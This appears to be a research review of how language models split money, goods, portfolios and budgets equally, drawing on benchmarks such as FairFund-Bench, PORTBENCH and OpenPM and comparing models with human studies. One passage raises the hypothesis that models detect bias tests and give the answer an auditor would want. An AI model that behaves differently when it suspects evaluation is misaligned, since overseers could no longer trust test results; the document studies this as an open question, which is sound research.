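A λ of 0.3 is easier to interpret if the tester knows what people score on the same task. The published human experiments are a good source of designs, but some of their effects are smaller than first reported. In *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, Li (2022) recruited 607 Americans to repeat three of the 2005 studies by Fox, Ratner and Lieb. The difference was 2.12 standard deviations for the financial aid brackets, down from 3.54 in the original, and 0.43 for the charity funds, down from 1.34. Grouping also affected people's choices of wine, but contrary to the original finding, those who knew more about wine were no less susceptible. The task with candies in bowls is a poor choice because later researchers could not reproduce its effect.

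The old items also need repair. In a review in Peer Community In's *Testing the replicability of diversification bias and partition dependence* (2022), Leonardo Cohen noted that the wines were by then more than 15 years old and that inflation had made the income brackets out of date. He also expected people to misunderstand the charity task, which asked them to divide 100% between national and international funds and then another 100% among the national ones. An agent could misunderstand it in the same way, and the tester would wrongly count the result as partition dependence. Cohen also objected to analysing percentages with a standard t-test, which ignores the limits at 0 and 100.

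A model's training data may also include descriptions of these experiments, from which it could have learned the "right" answer. New items with the same structure are safer, as long as people answer them too. Each person should see only one menu, just as each conversation with the agent contains only one.

### Why consistency scores miss the habit

Economists often judge budget decisions by whether they contradict each other. If someone buys bundle X when they could have had bundle Y, and later buys Y when X was cheaper, no stable set of preferences explains both purchases. A standard measure of consistency, the critical cost efficiency index, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no contradictions and 0.95 means the contradictions disappear if one allows for waste of 5% of the budget.

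Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this score to test GPT-3.5 Turbo in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two assets. Each asset had its own return in dollars per point, which changed from round to round, and only one asset would pay out, with a 50% chance for each. In three other versions, the model divided points between money today and money in a month, between itself and another person, and between meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times, for 10,000 decisions in total. GPT's average scores were between 0.997 and 0.999, while the 347 people who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

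An agent that puts 50 points in each asset every time scores a perfect 1. To see why, suppose an agent wants to maximize the product of the two possible payoffs, which is a simple case of Cobb-Douglas utility. If it puts a points in A, the payoffs are aM and (100 − a)N, and their product is MN × a(100 − a). This is largest at a = 50, whatever M and N are. An agent with this goal would therefore always split its points equally, and its choices would never contradict each other.

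Chen and colleagues also checked that the model bought less of an asset when its price rose. An agent that always splits its points in half passes that check perfectly, because the same 50 points buy twice as much of A when A's return doubles.

Three very different rules therefore get the same top score. The table shows what they do when A returns $1 a point and B returns $0.50.

| Rule | Points in A and B | Payoff if A pays | Payoff if B pays | Average payoff | Consistency score |
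|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always split in half | 50/50 | $50.00 | $25.00 | $37.50 | 1 |
| Split in proportion to the returns | 67/33 | $66.67 | $16.67 | $41.67 | 1 |
| Put everything in the higher return | 100/0 | $100.00 | $0.00 | $50.00 | 1 |

The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated from GPT's choices are more informative. One parameter in their model measures how strongly spending follows returns. It is 0 for an agent that always splits in half and 0.5 for one that splits in proportion to the returns. GPT-3.5 Turbo had values between 0.47 and 0.52 in the four versions, so it was close to the middle row of the table and did not just split in half.

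GPT's scores fell when the researchers restated the same prices as the number of points needed to earn a dollar. The average was 0.901 for the two assets and 0.698 for sharing with another person. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on the midpoint when a task is unfamiliar because "50-50 split" is such a common phrase in texts about allocation. This can only be part of the explanation, because a model that put 50 points on each side every time would still have scored 1.

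Wang and colleagues repeated the asset and sharing tasks in 2025 with newer models. On the asset task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 1.000, Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.980, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.953. All four scored between 0.968 and 0.999 on the sharing task. Asking all 25 questions in one prompt cut Qwen's asset score to 0.739 and Llama's to 0.841, but hardly affected the two larger models. Making the models choose from a list of values five points apart lowered only the smaller models' scores.

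The instructions for the asset task told the models to maximise their payoff. Putting everything in the asset with the higher return maximises the average payoff, and an equal split earns 25% less in the example above. A score of 1.000 is consistent with either allocation. Listing asset A on two lines with the same return would make this a test of partition dependence, since an agent that attends only to the payoffs should put the same total in A as before.

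## What models do when they divide money among people

An equal split may be the right answer when people have equal claims, so a model's equal-split rate means little unless one knows how the claimants differed.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, July 2026) varied those differences. It asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among two, four or five people who needed help with medical bills, rent or education. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4o; Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite; Grok 4.20 and 4.1 Fast; DeepSeek V3.2; Llama 4 Maverick; and Mistral Large.

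### Identical appeals under different names

Lukk wrote the appeals by hand, using about 1.3 million real campaigns from the fundraising site GoFundMe as a guide. Only the names, such as Emily Johnson or Aisha Washington, signalled race and gender.

In the obvious comparisons, the appeals were identical except for the name. In the disguised ones, each claimant also had a different story, and the names rotated across the stories so that no group had more moving stories over the whole set. Another set kept one story and changed only the cause of the need. For example, one claimant had lost a job because of weak sales, another had quit, and a third had lost one because of drinking.

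The models were told to allocate "based on funding priority" and to return only the amounts. The five-claimant version gave a sample answer that ran from $3,000 down to $1,000, so the prompt's wording did not encourage an equal split. The total also divides evenly by two, four and five, which avoids the rounding that three options require.

| What differed between the appeals | Claimants | Equal-split rate of the median model |
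|---|---|---|
| Name only (race) | 4 | 100% |
| Name only (gender) | 2 | 100% |
| Name only (race and gender) | 4 | 100% |
| Name (race) and story | 4 | 2% |
| Name (gender) and story | 2 | 28% |
| Cause of the need only | 5 | 3% |

Both race conditions had four claimants and the same $10,000, yet the rate of equal splits fell from 100% to 2% when the stories differed, so a fixed habit of dividing by n can't explain these figures.

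Exact equal splits could be rarer across racial groups (2%) than between men and women (28%) just because more people share the money, so the gap doesn't show that models treat men and women more equally. An equal split among four people requires three matches between amounts, instead of the one required for two people. If each match had a 28% chance, independently of the others, all three would occur about 2% of the time.

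Two models departed from the pattern in the obvious comparisons. Grok 4.20 split the money equally in only 32–38% of comparisons that varied race, or race and gender together. DeepSeek V3.2 split it equally in 58% of comparisons that varied gender, while every other model did so in more than 85%.

The average gap between racial groups was $36 in the obvious comparisons and $121 in the disguised ones. For gender, it was $25 and $102. The disguised gaps are about 5% of an equal share for race and 2% for gender. Some of the increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favoured. A model that always splits equally has a gap of zero, and almost any variation in its answers will raise it.

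Some models seemed to default to an equal split even when the task didn't allow one. Lukk also asked them to rank the same claimants, and they broke the instructions by giving everyone the same rank in 6.8% of cases where the race comparison was obvious and 0.06% of cases where it was disguised.

The cause of the need had a much larger effect than the names. Claimants whose trouble came from outside events got $469 more on average than those whose own choices had caused it, who in turn got $691 more than claimants with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Stigmatised claimants got another $795 on average if they said they had taken steps to recover, such as starting treatment. Grok 4.20 raised that average by adding $3,508, and without it the figure would be roughly $590.

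These amounts depend on the prompt's wording. In the disguised comparisons of causes, the median model's gap between the amounts given for outside events and for the claimant's own choices was $165 under the standard prompt, $280 when models were asked who would benefit most, and $381 when they were asked who was most deserving.

A 3% equal-split rate doesn't rule out a weaker pull towards equality. But calculating λ requires a second grouping of the claimants, and the prompt gave each claimant exactly one line.

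### Three readings of the equal splits

Lukk suggests that the models may detect that they are being tested. Real casework almost never includes four identical letters under four names, and a model that identifies the case as a likely test may give the answer that looks best. If so, equal splits should be less common when the same four letters appear in a setting that the model treats as real.

A model could also reproduce an answer it learned from bias tests during training, without working out what the prompt is for. If so, a realistic setting should make little difference as long as the letters still resemble a bias test. Equal splits should be more common when the letters differ in something bias tests usually cover, such as race, than when they differ only in a reference number or a month of birth.

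The most charitable reading is that equal treatment is correct, because a name has no bearing on need. A model that acts on this principle should also split equally between the reference numbers, and should do so in any setting.

The experiment included neither of these variations. It did compare names with causes of need, but the result fits all three readings. Most people think the cause of a need matters to some degree, so an equal split is neither obviously right nor what a model would predict an auditor wants. Bias tests also rarely cover causes of need. The comparison does rule out that models always split money equally between near-identical appeals.

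Lukk objects to the charitable reading because the same models produced gaps between groups when the stories differed, and a principle of equal treatment shouldn't depend on how obvious the comparison is. The objection is fair but not decisive. A model can follow the principle for identical letters by writing the same number four times, but when the stories differ, it has to judge how much each one deserves without letting the name influence it. It may fail to do that even if it "accepts" the principle. The gaps are also small and partly noise.

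Lukk thinks telling the explanations apart would require a model whose whole training process is public. Testing irrelevant differences other than race and gender would be an easier first step.

### Goods that cannot be cut up

Heirlooms and machines can't be divided into shares the way money can. An equal split can mean giving each person the same number of items, or giving out bundles that are worth the same to the people who receive them, and the two often conflict.

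Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had put to people in 2007. In one problem, three people share four goods. Person A values the goods at 48, 4, 3 and 45; person B at 25, 20, 40 and 15; and person C at 2, 1, 45 and 52. The question is which allocation is fairest. The table shows four possible answers.

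| Value received by A, B and C | Total | People who proposed it | Models for which it was the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45, 45 | 135 | 32.6% | none |
| 48, 60, 52 | 160 | 28.1% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (57%), GPT-4o (43%) |
| 48, 40, 52 (one good left over) | 140 | 18.4% | Gemini 1.5 Pro (29%) |
| 48, 20, 97 | 165 | 7.9% | Llama 3 70B (69%) |

The perfectly equal outcome was the most popular answer among people. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did.

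The models may, however, have failed to find the equal allocation rather than rejected it. When Hosseini and Khanna listed the five allocations that people most often proposed for this problem and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude chose the equal one more than 80% of the time. Finding it without a list is harder because there are 81 ways to hand out all four goods. The models' explanations suggest that they gave out the goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which seldom produces an equal allocation. But Gemini and Llama almost never chose the equal allocation, even from a list.

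Some problems also included a little money. In one, the natural allocation of goods left three people with 45, 40 and 45, with 5 units of money still to share. Giving all 5 to the second person makes everyone equal. About 55% of human respondents did this, compared with 8% of GPT-4o's answers, 2% of Gemini's and none of Claude's or Llama's.

When everyone valued the goods identically, all the models except GPT-4o divided the money equally, which left the outcomes unequal. Suppose two people get one item each, both value the items at 60 and 40, and there are 20 units of money to divide. If each person gets 10 units, they end up with 70 and 50. If the person with the item valued at 40 gets all 20, both end up with 60. This is the clearest case in these studies where an equal split was a mistake. The models behaved like the Barclays customers who split their purchases equally and ignored what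 they already held.

*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on thousands of randomly generated problems, typically with five people and 15 goods. The prompt asked for a fair allocation without defining "fair". On average, the models achieved 92–94% of the highest possible total value.

The models did much worse on a standard test of envy. A division passes if each person values their own bundle at least as much as anyone else's with one item removed. A score of 100% means everyone passes, and 50% means someone values their own bundle only half as much as another person's, even after the removal. GPT-4o averaged 35%, Claude 36% and Gemini 17%. An algorithm that maximises the product of the values people place on their own bundles scored 100% and still achieved 86% of the highest total value.

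These models were more likely to give everyone the same number of items when there were exactly as many goods as people, even when another allocation would have produced more value. This tendency weakened sharply when there were more goods than people.

Cookson and colleagues also varied the layout of the prompt, listing the values either person by person or good by good. When the values were listed good by good, Claude and Gemini chose allocations with more total value and more envy, while GPT-4o's allocations hardly changed. That layout puts everyone's value for a good on one line, which makes it easy to see who values it most, so the higher total may partly reflect easier arithmetic rather than a view of fairness. Changing the story from people and objects to siblings and heirlooms, or to teams and machines, had little effect.

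The answer format may have had the same effect. Cookson and colleagues had the models name a recipient for each good without showing any reasoning. Hosseini and Khanna found that a similar format made several models more likely to give each good to whoever valued it most. The order of the goods also mattered under that format, where Gemini chose one particular allocation in 99 of 100 attempts, but in only 7 after the researchers shuffled the goods.

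Arithmetic alone can't explain the envy scores, at least for GPT-4o and Gemini. As people's total valuations grew further apart, both models' allocations produced more envy. When Cookson and colleagues restated the envy test as a bare mathematical problem, without mentioning fairness or goods, this increase disappeared. Claude still favoured total value.

### Judging one's own share

In *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), the model is one of the recipients. It plays one of four pirates dividing ten items and says whether its bundle is acceptable. Seven models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, answered the same questions as 150 people.

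Here, a 1/n share is a standard for judging the result. A bundle passes if it is worth at least 1/n of the whole to the person who receives it. In one example with n = 4, the whole treasure is worth $236 to a pirate, so a quarter is $59 and a bundle worth $73 passes. Han and colleagues examined the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4-14B, and found that 75–100% of their answers relied mainly on this check when the models saw only their own bundle.

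People accepted 80% of the bundles that met or came close to the 1/n standard, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33%. When the other pirates' bundles were shown too, people accepted 86% and GPT-5.6-Terra 19%. The model's rate probably fell because it was now shown a bundle that it would have chosen over its own. DeepSeek-70B was much closer to people, accepting 77% when the other bundles were hidden and 73% when they were shown.

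The three models with visible reasoning used the 1/n check to judge fairness in some decisions but not others. When asked whether they wanted to swap bundles with another pirate, the models mostly considered their own gain, unless the allocation was already free of envy.

### When only one patient can have the kidney

A kidney can go to only one patient, so the closest equivalent to an equal split is an equal chance of receiving it. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between two patients or decide at random. Unlike patient A, patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or abused drugs, but B had since stopped and had the same medical prospects as A.

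The models decided at random 83% of the time. Among people who had answered the same question in an earlier study, 68% gave the kidney to A and 3% gave it to B. In a related set of questions, the models rated the patient about as responsible for the harmful behaviour as people did (4.43 versus 4.42 on a five-point scale). But they rated it more unfair than people did to let that behaviour decide who got the kidney (5.6 versus 3.9 out of 7).

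The 83% is partly a result of the procedure, in which each model answered a series of similar questions in one conversation. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question separately, the figure fell to 64%. Llama 4 Scout was an exception to the pattern, choosing A almost every time and never deciding at random.

Dickerson and colleagues found in 2025 that models rarely chose to flip a coin between kidney patients who differed in age, number of dependants or general health, so the models weren't avoiding hard choices in general.

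These results seem to conflict with Lukk's finding that models give less money to people whose own choices caused their need. Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning, and its results may help explain the conflict. It decided at random in every kidney and lung cancer trial that involved a smoker. In a version about hip surgery, where smoking raises the risk of infection and slow healing, it chose the non-smoker 85% of the time. In Lukk's test, it gave less money to claimants who had caused their own need.

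One explanation is that Haiku ignores past blame unless it affects how much good the help will do. A claimant who is still drinking may soon need rent money again, which would also explain why the models gave more to those in treatment. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because claimants also lost money for lapses that are less relevant to the future, such as putting off a car repair. The prompts also differed, since one asked for funding priorities and the other offered a random choice. The shift in the hip surgery case was concentrated in a few models and was not statistically significant across all of them. But the difference between the patients changed while their number stayed at two, so the number of claimants can't explain why Haiku gave them equal chances in one case and chose between them in another.

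## What models do when they build investment portfolios

Fairness can't justify splitting a portfolio equally, because funds and shares aren't owed equal treatment. Estimation error sometimes can justify it, because equal weights are hard to beat when investors have to guess future returns. The distance between a model's portfolios and equal weights doesn't show whether the model invests well, since a model can move far from an equal split and get worse results.

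### Ten models and a list of 98 assets

*PORTBENCH* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) examines both questions in ten Chinese models: Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GLM-5.1, Doubao-Seed-2.0 Lite and Pro, Hunyuan3-Preview, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. The models chose from 98 assets: 43 shares and share funds, 16 commodities, 15 bonds, 10 property investments, 10 cryptocurrencies and 4 cash-like products. Each month from February to December 2024, every model built three portfolios, one each for a conservative, a balanced and an aggressive investor, for a total of 330. The models received recent returns, correlations and news. They rated the assets, then chose what to buy or sell, then set the weights, with a separate prompt for each step.

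On average, 30.6% of the money would have to move to turn one of these portfolios into an equal split over the menu. Most of that gap comes from assets the models left out. The models held 73 assets on average, and a portfolio that omits 25 of 98 assets is at least 25.5% away from an equal split, however it divides the money among the rest. The models also put unequal amounts into the assets they held, and their portfolios were about as concentrated as an equal split over 50 assets. By contrast, the pension savers in Huberman and Jiang's data typically used three or four funds, however many the plan offered.

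The portfolios were much further from a reference portfolio, at 89.0% on average. To calculate this reference for each date and investor, a program keeps only the assets that rose by more than 2% over the previous 60 trading days, plus all bonds and cash-like products. It then finds the weights that would have earned the most return per unit of volatility over the same period, within the investor's limits. The conservative investor, for example, can hold at most 40% in shares and cryptocurrencies and must hold at least 40% in bonds and cash.

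A distance of 89% is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because an equal split would be about as far from the reference. The reference holds only 8 to 14 of the 98 assets, so an equal split puts at most 14% of its money in those assets. The reference is also a doubtful guide to the best portfolio, because it is optimised on 60 days of past returns, and DeMiguel and colleagues found that even ten years of data was usually too little. Zhao and colleagues use it as a reproducible target and judge the investment results separately.

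Equal weights are a poor choice for some of these investors because of the mix of assets on the menu. An equal split over the 98 assets puts 54% in shares and cryptocurrencies and 19% in bonds and cash, which breaks both of the conservative investor's limits. Only 2 of the 110 portfolios the models built for this investor met both limits.

The mix of options on the menu may have influenced the models' allocations, which would produce this result, but there is a simpler explanation. The investor's profile appeared in the first two prompts but not in the one that set the weights, so the models may not have applied the investor's limits at that step. A second menu with fewer shares and more bonds would help to separate the two explanations, but every model saw the same list.

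The models can calculate an uneven split when one is needed. In a separate set of questions, Zhao and colleagues supplied the statistics for two assets and asked for the lowest-risk split that still earned a minimum return. Six of the ten models scored a perfect 1.00 and the worst scored 0.956, on a measure that gives full marks to a 50/50 answer only when 50/50 is correct. When the task was to maximise return per unit of risk across three or more assets, scores ranged from 0.230 to 0.992. An inability to work out unequal weights for two assets therefore doesn't explain why the models' portfolios are broad.

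### Whether the departures paid

In 2024, half of the 30 combinations of model and investor had a higher Sharpe ratio than an equally weighted portfolio. Zhao and colleagues also tested the models in three periods of market stress, with weekly instead of monthly decisions.

| Period | Sharpe ratio of equal weights | Combinations that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2015 to February 2016 | −1.047 | 27 of 30 |
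| February to May 2020 | −0.602 | 23 of 30 |
| May to December 2022 | −0.540 | 0 of 30 |
| 2024 | 0.710 | 15 of 30 |

The models therefore won 65 of 120 comparisons, or 54%. This is weaker evidence than 120 independent trials would give, because all 30 combinations in a period faced the same market. When 27 of them win in one period and none win in another, the results look more like two bets decided by luck than 60 tests of skill.

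The 2024 results for each type of investor support the same conclusion. Three of the ten models beat the equal-weight portfolio for the conservative investor, five for the balanced one and seven for the aggressive one. The equal-weight portfolio was the same for all three investors. The aggressive portfolios held more shares and cryptocurrencies, and 2024 was a good year for shares.

All four periods are also in the past, so the models may have learned from their training data which investments did well. That could inflate their results, although it evidently didn't help them in 2022. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by running six of the models on live data in July 2026, but 12 trading days is too short a time to judge returns.

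Another test depends less on the period. Zhao and colleagues took each of the 330 portfolios from 2024, kept the same assets and the same total in each asset class, and made the amounts equal within each class. If a model had put 30% of the money in 20 shares, for example, each share now got 1.5%. They then estimated the volatility of both versions from the previous 60 trading days. The equalised version had lower volatility in 271 of the 330 cases, and the average reduction was 8.5%. The reduction averaged 1.6% for the conservative portfolios and 14.4% for the aggressive ones. Across models, it ranged from about 2% for the two DeepSeek models to 18% for Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.6-Plus.

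This is because the models put extra money into assets that rise and fall together. On 1 November 2024, Doubao-Seed-2.0 Pro held 82 assets for the balanced investor, but the pair that added most to the portfolio's risk was Nvidia and Broadcom, two chipmakers whose returns had a correlation of 0.77. It also held a technology fund whose returns had a correlation of 0.89 with Nvidia's. Equalising the amounts within each asset class cut the estimated volatility by 8%.

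The test provides reasonable evidence that the uneven weights added avoidable risk, but it didn't measure their effect on returns. In 2024 the portfolios further from equal weights were more volatile and had larger losses during the year, but they also tended to have higher Sharpe ratios. Equalising the weights might therefore have lowered an investor's Sharpe ratio.

### The same evidence, five portfolio builders

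A model may earn less than an equal split would because it judged the market badly, or because it built a bad portfolio from good judgments. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separated these two steps. First, a program picked up to 50 easily traded companies from the S&P 500. Six copies of a model then acted as analysts, each scoring every company from −1 to 1 on one kind of evidence, such as news, price movements or company filings. Another model used all the scores to divide $1 million among at most 20 of the companies, with no more than 10% of the money in each. It bought the shares on 2 March 2026 and held them until 1 May.

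The researchers gave the same saved analyst scores to five portfolio builders: two OpenAI models (GPT-5 and the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini), Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. They shuffled the companies so that a fixed order couldn't influence the portfolios. They repeated this with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the analyst, using three sets of scores from each and lists of 30, 40 and 50 companies. The table gives the average return with 50 companies and the number of wins over equal weights across all three list lengths.

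| Portfolio builder | Return, DeepSeek analysts | Wins | Return, GPT-5 analysts | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0% | 5 of 9 | 12.5% | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.4% | 2 of 9 | 10.8% | 9 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.2% | 2 of 9 | 11.1% | 8 of 9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.1% | 0 of 9 | 8.3% | 8 of 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 0 of 9 | 5.1% | 4 of 9 |
| Equal weights | 8.0% | – | 7.2% | – |

Four of the five builders beat equal weights on average when they used GPT-5's analysis, but none did when they used DeepSeek's. The equal-weight portfolio earned about the same with either analysis, so the two shortlists were about equally good. GPT-5's analysis gave better information about which companies on the shortlist deserved more money, which an equal split doesn't use.

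"Equal weights" here means putting 5% in each of the 20 companies with the highest average analyst scores, not splitting the money equally over all 50 companies on the menu, so it already relies on the analysts to choose. Cai and colleagues also tried equal splits over 20 companies drawn at random, which earned 0.7% on average. Random draws from a list should on average earn what the whole list earns, so a true 1/n split over all 50 companies would probably have earned close to 1%. Nearly all the average returns in the table are higher than that, so whether the models beat an equal split depends heavily on which companies the split covers.

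GPT-5 and Opus, the two builders with the most wins, also stayed closest to the equal-weight shortlist. For each of them, about three-quarters of the companies in either its portfolio or the shortlist appeared in both, compared with 39% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 and Opus mainly changed how much they invested in each company.

GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, usually chose about ten companies and put a little over 9% in each, close to an equal split among them. But the limit of 10% per company almost forces this, because ten companies can use the whole budget only if each gets exactly 10%. These portfolios therefore don't show whether the model tends to split equally or the cap produced the result. Tests should set caps well above the equal share to separate the two.

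### How much depended on Intel

Much of the difference between the builders comes from one company, the chipmaker Intel. In one of the runs with GPT-5's analysis, GPT-5 as builder put 8.5% of the money in Intel, and that stake earned about $104,000 of the portfolio's $110,000 profit. GPT-4o-mini, given the same scores, left Intel out and made about $3,000. In the one run of three where GPT-4o-mini bought Intel, it earned 13.1%.

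Intel also explains why the analysis mattered so much. GPT-5's analysts ranked it second of the 50 companies in that run, while DeepSeek's ranked it seventh. When GPT-5 built the portfolio from DeepSeek's scores, it bought no Intel and earned 3.1%, compared with 11.5% when it used the scores from GPT-5's analysts.

The equal-weight portfolio held Intel in both cases, since Intel ranked second and seventh, within the top 20. A profit of $104,000 on an $85,000 stake is a gain of about 122%. At that rate, a 5% stake would have earned about $61,000, or roughly six of the seven to eight percentage points that equal weights returned. So the benchmark was hard to beat partly because it held every well-rated company, including the one that more than doubled. Spreading money has this advantage when nobody knows which company will rise most. But two months of returns dominated by one stock are weak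 evidence about any model's skill.

The models' ranking also changed when they could trade every day. Cai and colleagues ran each builder once over 44 daily decisions, with DeepSeek as the analyst. Opus earned 13.7% after trading costs and DeepSeek 9.7%, while GPT-5, the best builder in the first experiment, came last with 4.2%. A fund tracking the S&P 500 earned 5.8%. Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o-mini traded about twice as much as the others and lost 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points to costs, which brought Qwen3-Max's return below the index fund's.

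Cai and colleagues say that 90% of the combinations of model and investor in the earlier benchmark by Zhao and colleagues fail to beat equal weights. The current version of that benchmark doesn't support this figure. The corresponding counts are 15 of 30 for 2024 and 55 of 120 over all four periods.

### Household advice from a list of 20 products

A model that split money equally across a fixed list of products would give every client the same portfolio, but clients want one that suits them. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested how far models adapt their recommendations to the client. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, family, goals and willingness to take risks. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano each recommended a portfolio for every client from the same list of 20 products, which ranged from a savings account to cryptocurrency.

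The models split the money unequally across the listed products. Ross and Lo measured concentration by squaring each product's share and summing the squares. An equal split over 20 products scores 0.05, and putting everything in one product scores 1. Without web search, the models averaged between 0.17 and 0.20, about the same as an equal split over five or six products.

The index rules out an equal split across the whole menu, but it can't show whether the models split equally among a shortlist of five or six products. Five products at 20% each score 0.20, and an uneven split of 30/20/20/15/10/5 scores almost the same, at 0.205.

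The portfolios also differed between clients, mostly because of the clients' stated risk tolerance. Ross and Lo fitted a simple statistical model to predict each recommendation from the client's details, then measured how much of the prediction rested on each detail. For the amount in shares, risk tolerance accounted for 88% of the predictive weight with GPT-4o, 69% with GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% with GPT-5.4 and 54% with GPT-5.4 Mini. Income hardly mattered. Ross and Lo object that good advice also depends on how much risk a client can afford, for example because retirement is near or savings are small.

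These models simplify by basing portfolios on one feature of the client, risk tolerance. This differs from a 1/n split, which depends only on the number of options listed. A model could still combine the two by using risk tolerance to choose a shortlist and then dividing the money evenly across it. Nobody has reported how often that happens.

Round numbers make equal splitting harder to measure. Without web search, between 89% and 100% of the percentages in the models' portfolios were multiples of five, compared with the 20% expected if every whole number were equally likely. A model that writes only multiples of five can split money equally over 2, 4, 5, 10 or 20 products, but not over 3, 6, 7, 8 or 9. It may round equal shares of six products to 20/20/15/15/15/15, which the equal-split rate counts as unequal. Rounding may also make an unequal split look equal, for example by turning 52/48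 into 50/50.

When the models had to search the web first, the proportion of multiples of five fell to between 63% and 69% for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for GPT-4o. The portfolios also became less concentrated. GPT-4o's concentration score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, equivalent to an equal split across seven or eight products instead of about five. But the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios became more alike across clients, so a portfolio can move towards equal weights while suiting its owner less.

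Ross and Lo never changed the list of options, so their results can't show whether the list influenced the models. Six of its 20 lines are shares and share funds, which would get 30% of the money under an equal split. Merging the four index funds into one line would leave three such lines out of 17 and lower that figure to 18%. If the models' average allocation to shares also fell, that would be evidence of partition dependence.

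### Advice when nobody supplies a menu

Most people who ask for financial advice don't provide a list of products. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances in their own words and to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They gave these requests to GPT-5.2, then simulated the lives of 1,000 people who followed its advice every year from age 22. GPT-5 Mini converted the written advice into amounts for four kinds of investment: bonds and cash, diversified share funds, individual shares, and other risky assets such as cryptocurrency and gold.

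An equal split over these four categories would put 25% in individual stocks and 25% in other risky assets such as cryptocurrency and gold. GPT-5.2's advice put an average of about 1% in those two categories combined. It put about 65% of savings in stocks on average, almost all of it in diversified funds, and that percentage declined after the age of about 45. However, GPT-5.2 never saw the four categories. The nearest thing to a list of options was the survey's instruction to ask how to divide savings between stocks and safer options. GPT-5.2's average clearly differed from 50/50 and changed with age, but an average can't show how many individual answers were exactly 50/50.

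Round numbers were again common in the advice. Of the saving rates, 31% were multiples of 10%, and 34% of the amounts to save were multiples of $5,000. The share of saving rates that were multiples of 10% fell to 19% when GPT-5.2 was asked for figures directly and given full details of the person's finances.

GPT-5.2 also seldom recommended rebalancing (selling some of what has risen and buying what has lagged). The proportion held in shares changed almost exactly as market returns alone would have changed it, and a more detailed prompt that mentioned financial theory made no difference. Choukhmane and colleagues explain that the model tends to advise on new savings and leave existing holdings alone.

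An agent with this habit can't keep an equal-weight portfolio even if it starts with one. Like the Barclays customers, it could split every new purchase equally while its holdings became less and less equal.

The answers also varied when the researchers repeated the same request. Across five repeats, the recommended percentage in stocks typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. In the earlier example, where stocks go from one menu line in four to three in four, a λ of 0.1 changes the percentage in stocks by only five points, so a tester would need many answers per menu to detect it. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar overall results with Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

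Older models gave less cautious advice. In *Biased echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT 3.5, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000, and requested a table of specific investments with an amount for each. The imaginary investors were 15, 30 or 50 years old and had a low, medium or high appetite for risk. The researchers collected 270 portfolios around mid-2023, again without giving the models a list of investments to choose from.

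More than 93% of the money in shares went to American companies, compared with 59% in the researchers' benchmark, a fund that tracks shares around the world. Over half of the money went to individual shares or to funds whose managers pick investments, which tend to be riskier or more expensive than funds that follow an index. In a later check, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed similar patterns. Over the following 18 months, Copilot's portfolios had significantly lower Sharpe ratios, a measure of return relative to risk, than the world fund. The other two models' ratios did not differ significantly from the fund's.

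Winder and colleagues compared the portfolios with a world fund, not with equal weights, so their figures don't show how evenly the models divided the $10,000. Their findings do show that when a model writes its own list, its choice of investments can do more harm than the way it divides the money. Suppose it suggests $2,500 each for Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and a fund of large American companies. The split is equal, but all the money is in American shares, and the fund also holds the other three companies. Winder and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could count how many of the 270 portfolios were split equally across the investments the model had listed.

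## What models do when they share out work and computing budgets

When a job has several phases or several agents, one model often decides how much each may spend or who does what. Companies that provide language models charge by the token, a short piece of text, so every step an agent takes costs money. Researchers can see within minutes how well a split of a computing budget worked and run the same job again with a different one, whereas it can take years to learn whether a portfolio's weights were sensible.

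### Four phases and about one cent

*ZEBRA* (Hamri and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studied this decision on programming problems. Each problem went through four phases: planning, breaking the plan into subtasks, writing the code, and refining it by reviewing and rewriting. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini handled the first three phases, and the larger GPT-4o, which costs about 17 times as much, handled the refining. GPT-4o also acted as the controller, the model that decides on the budget before the work starts. In the main tests, the budget was 50% or 80% of the problem's average cost without a limit. The 50% budget was about 1.2 cents per problem.

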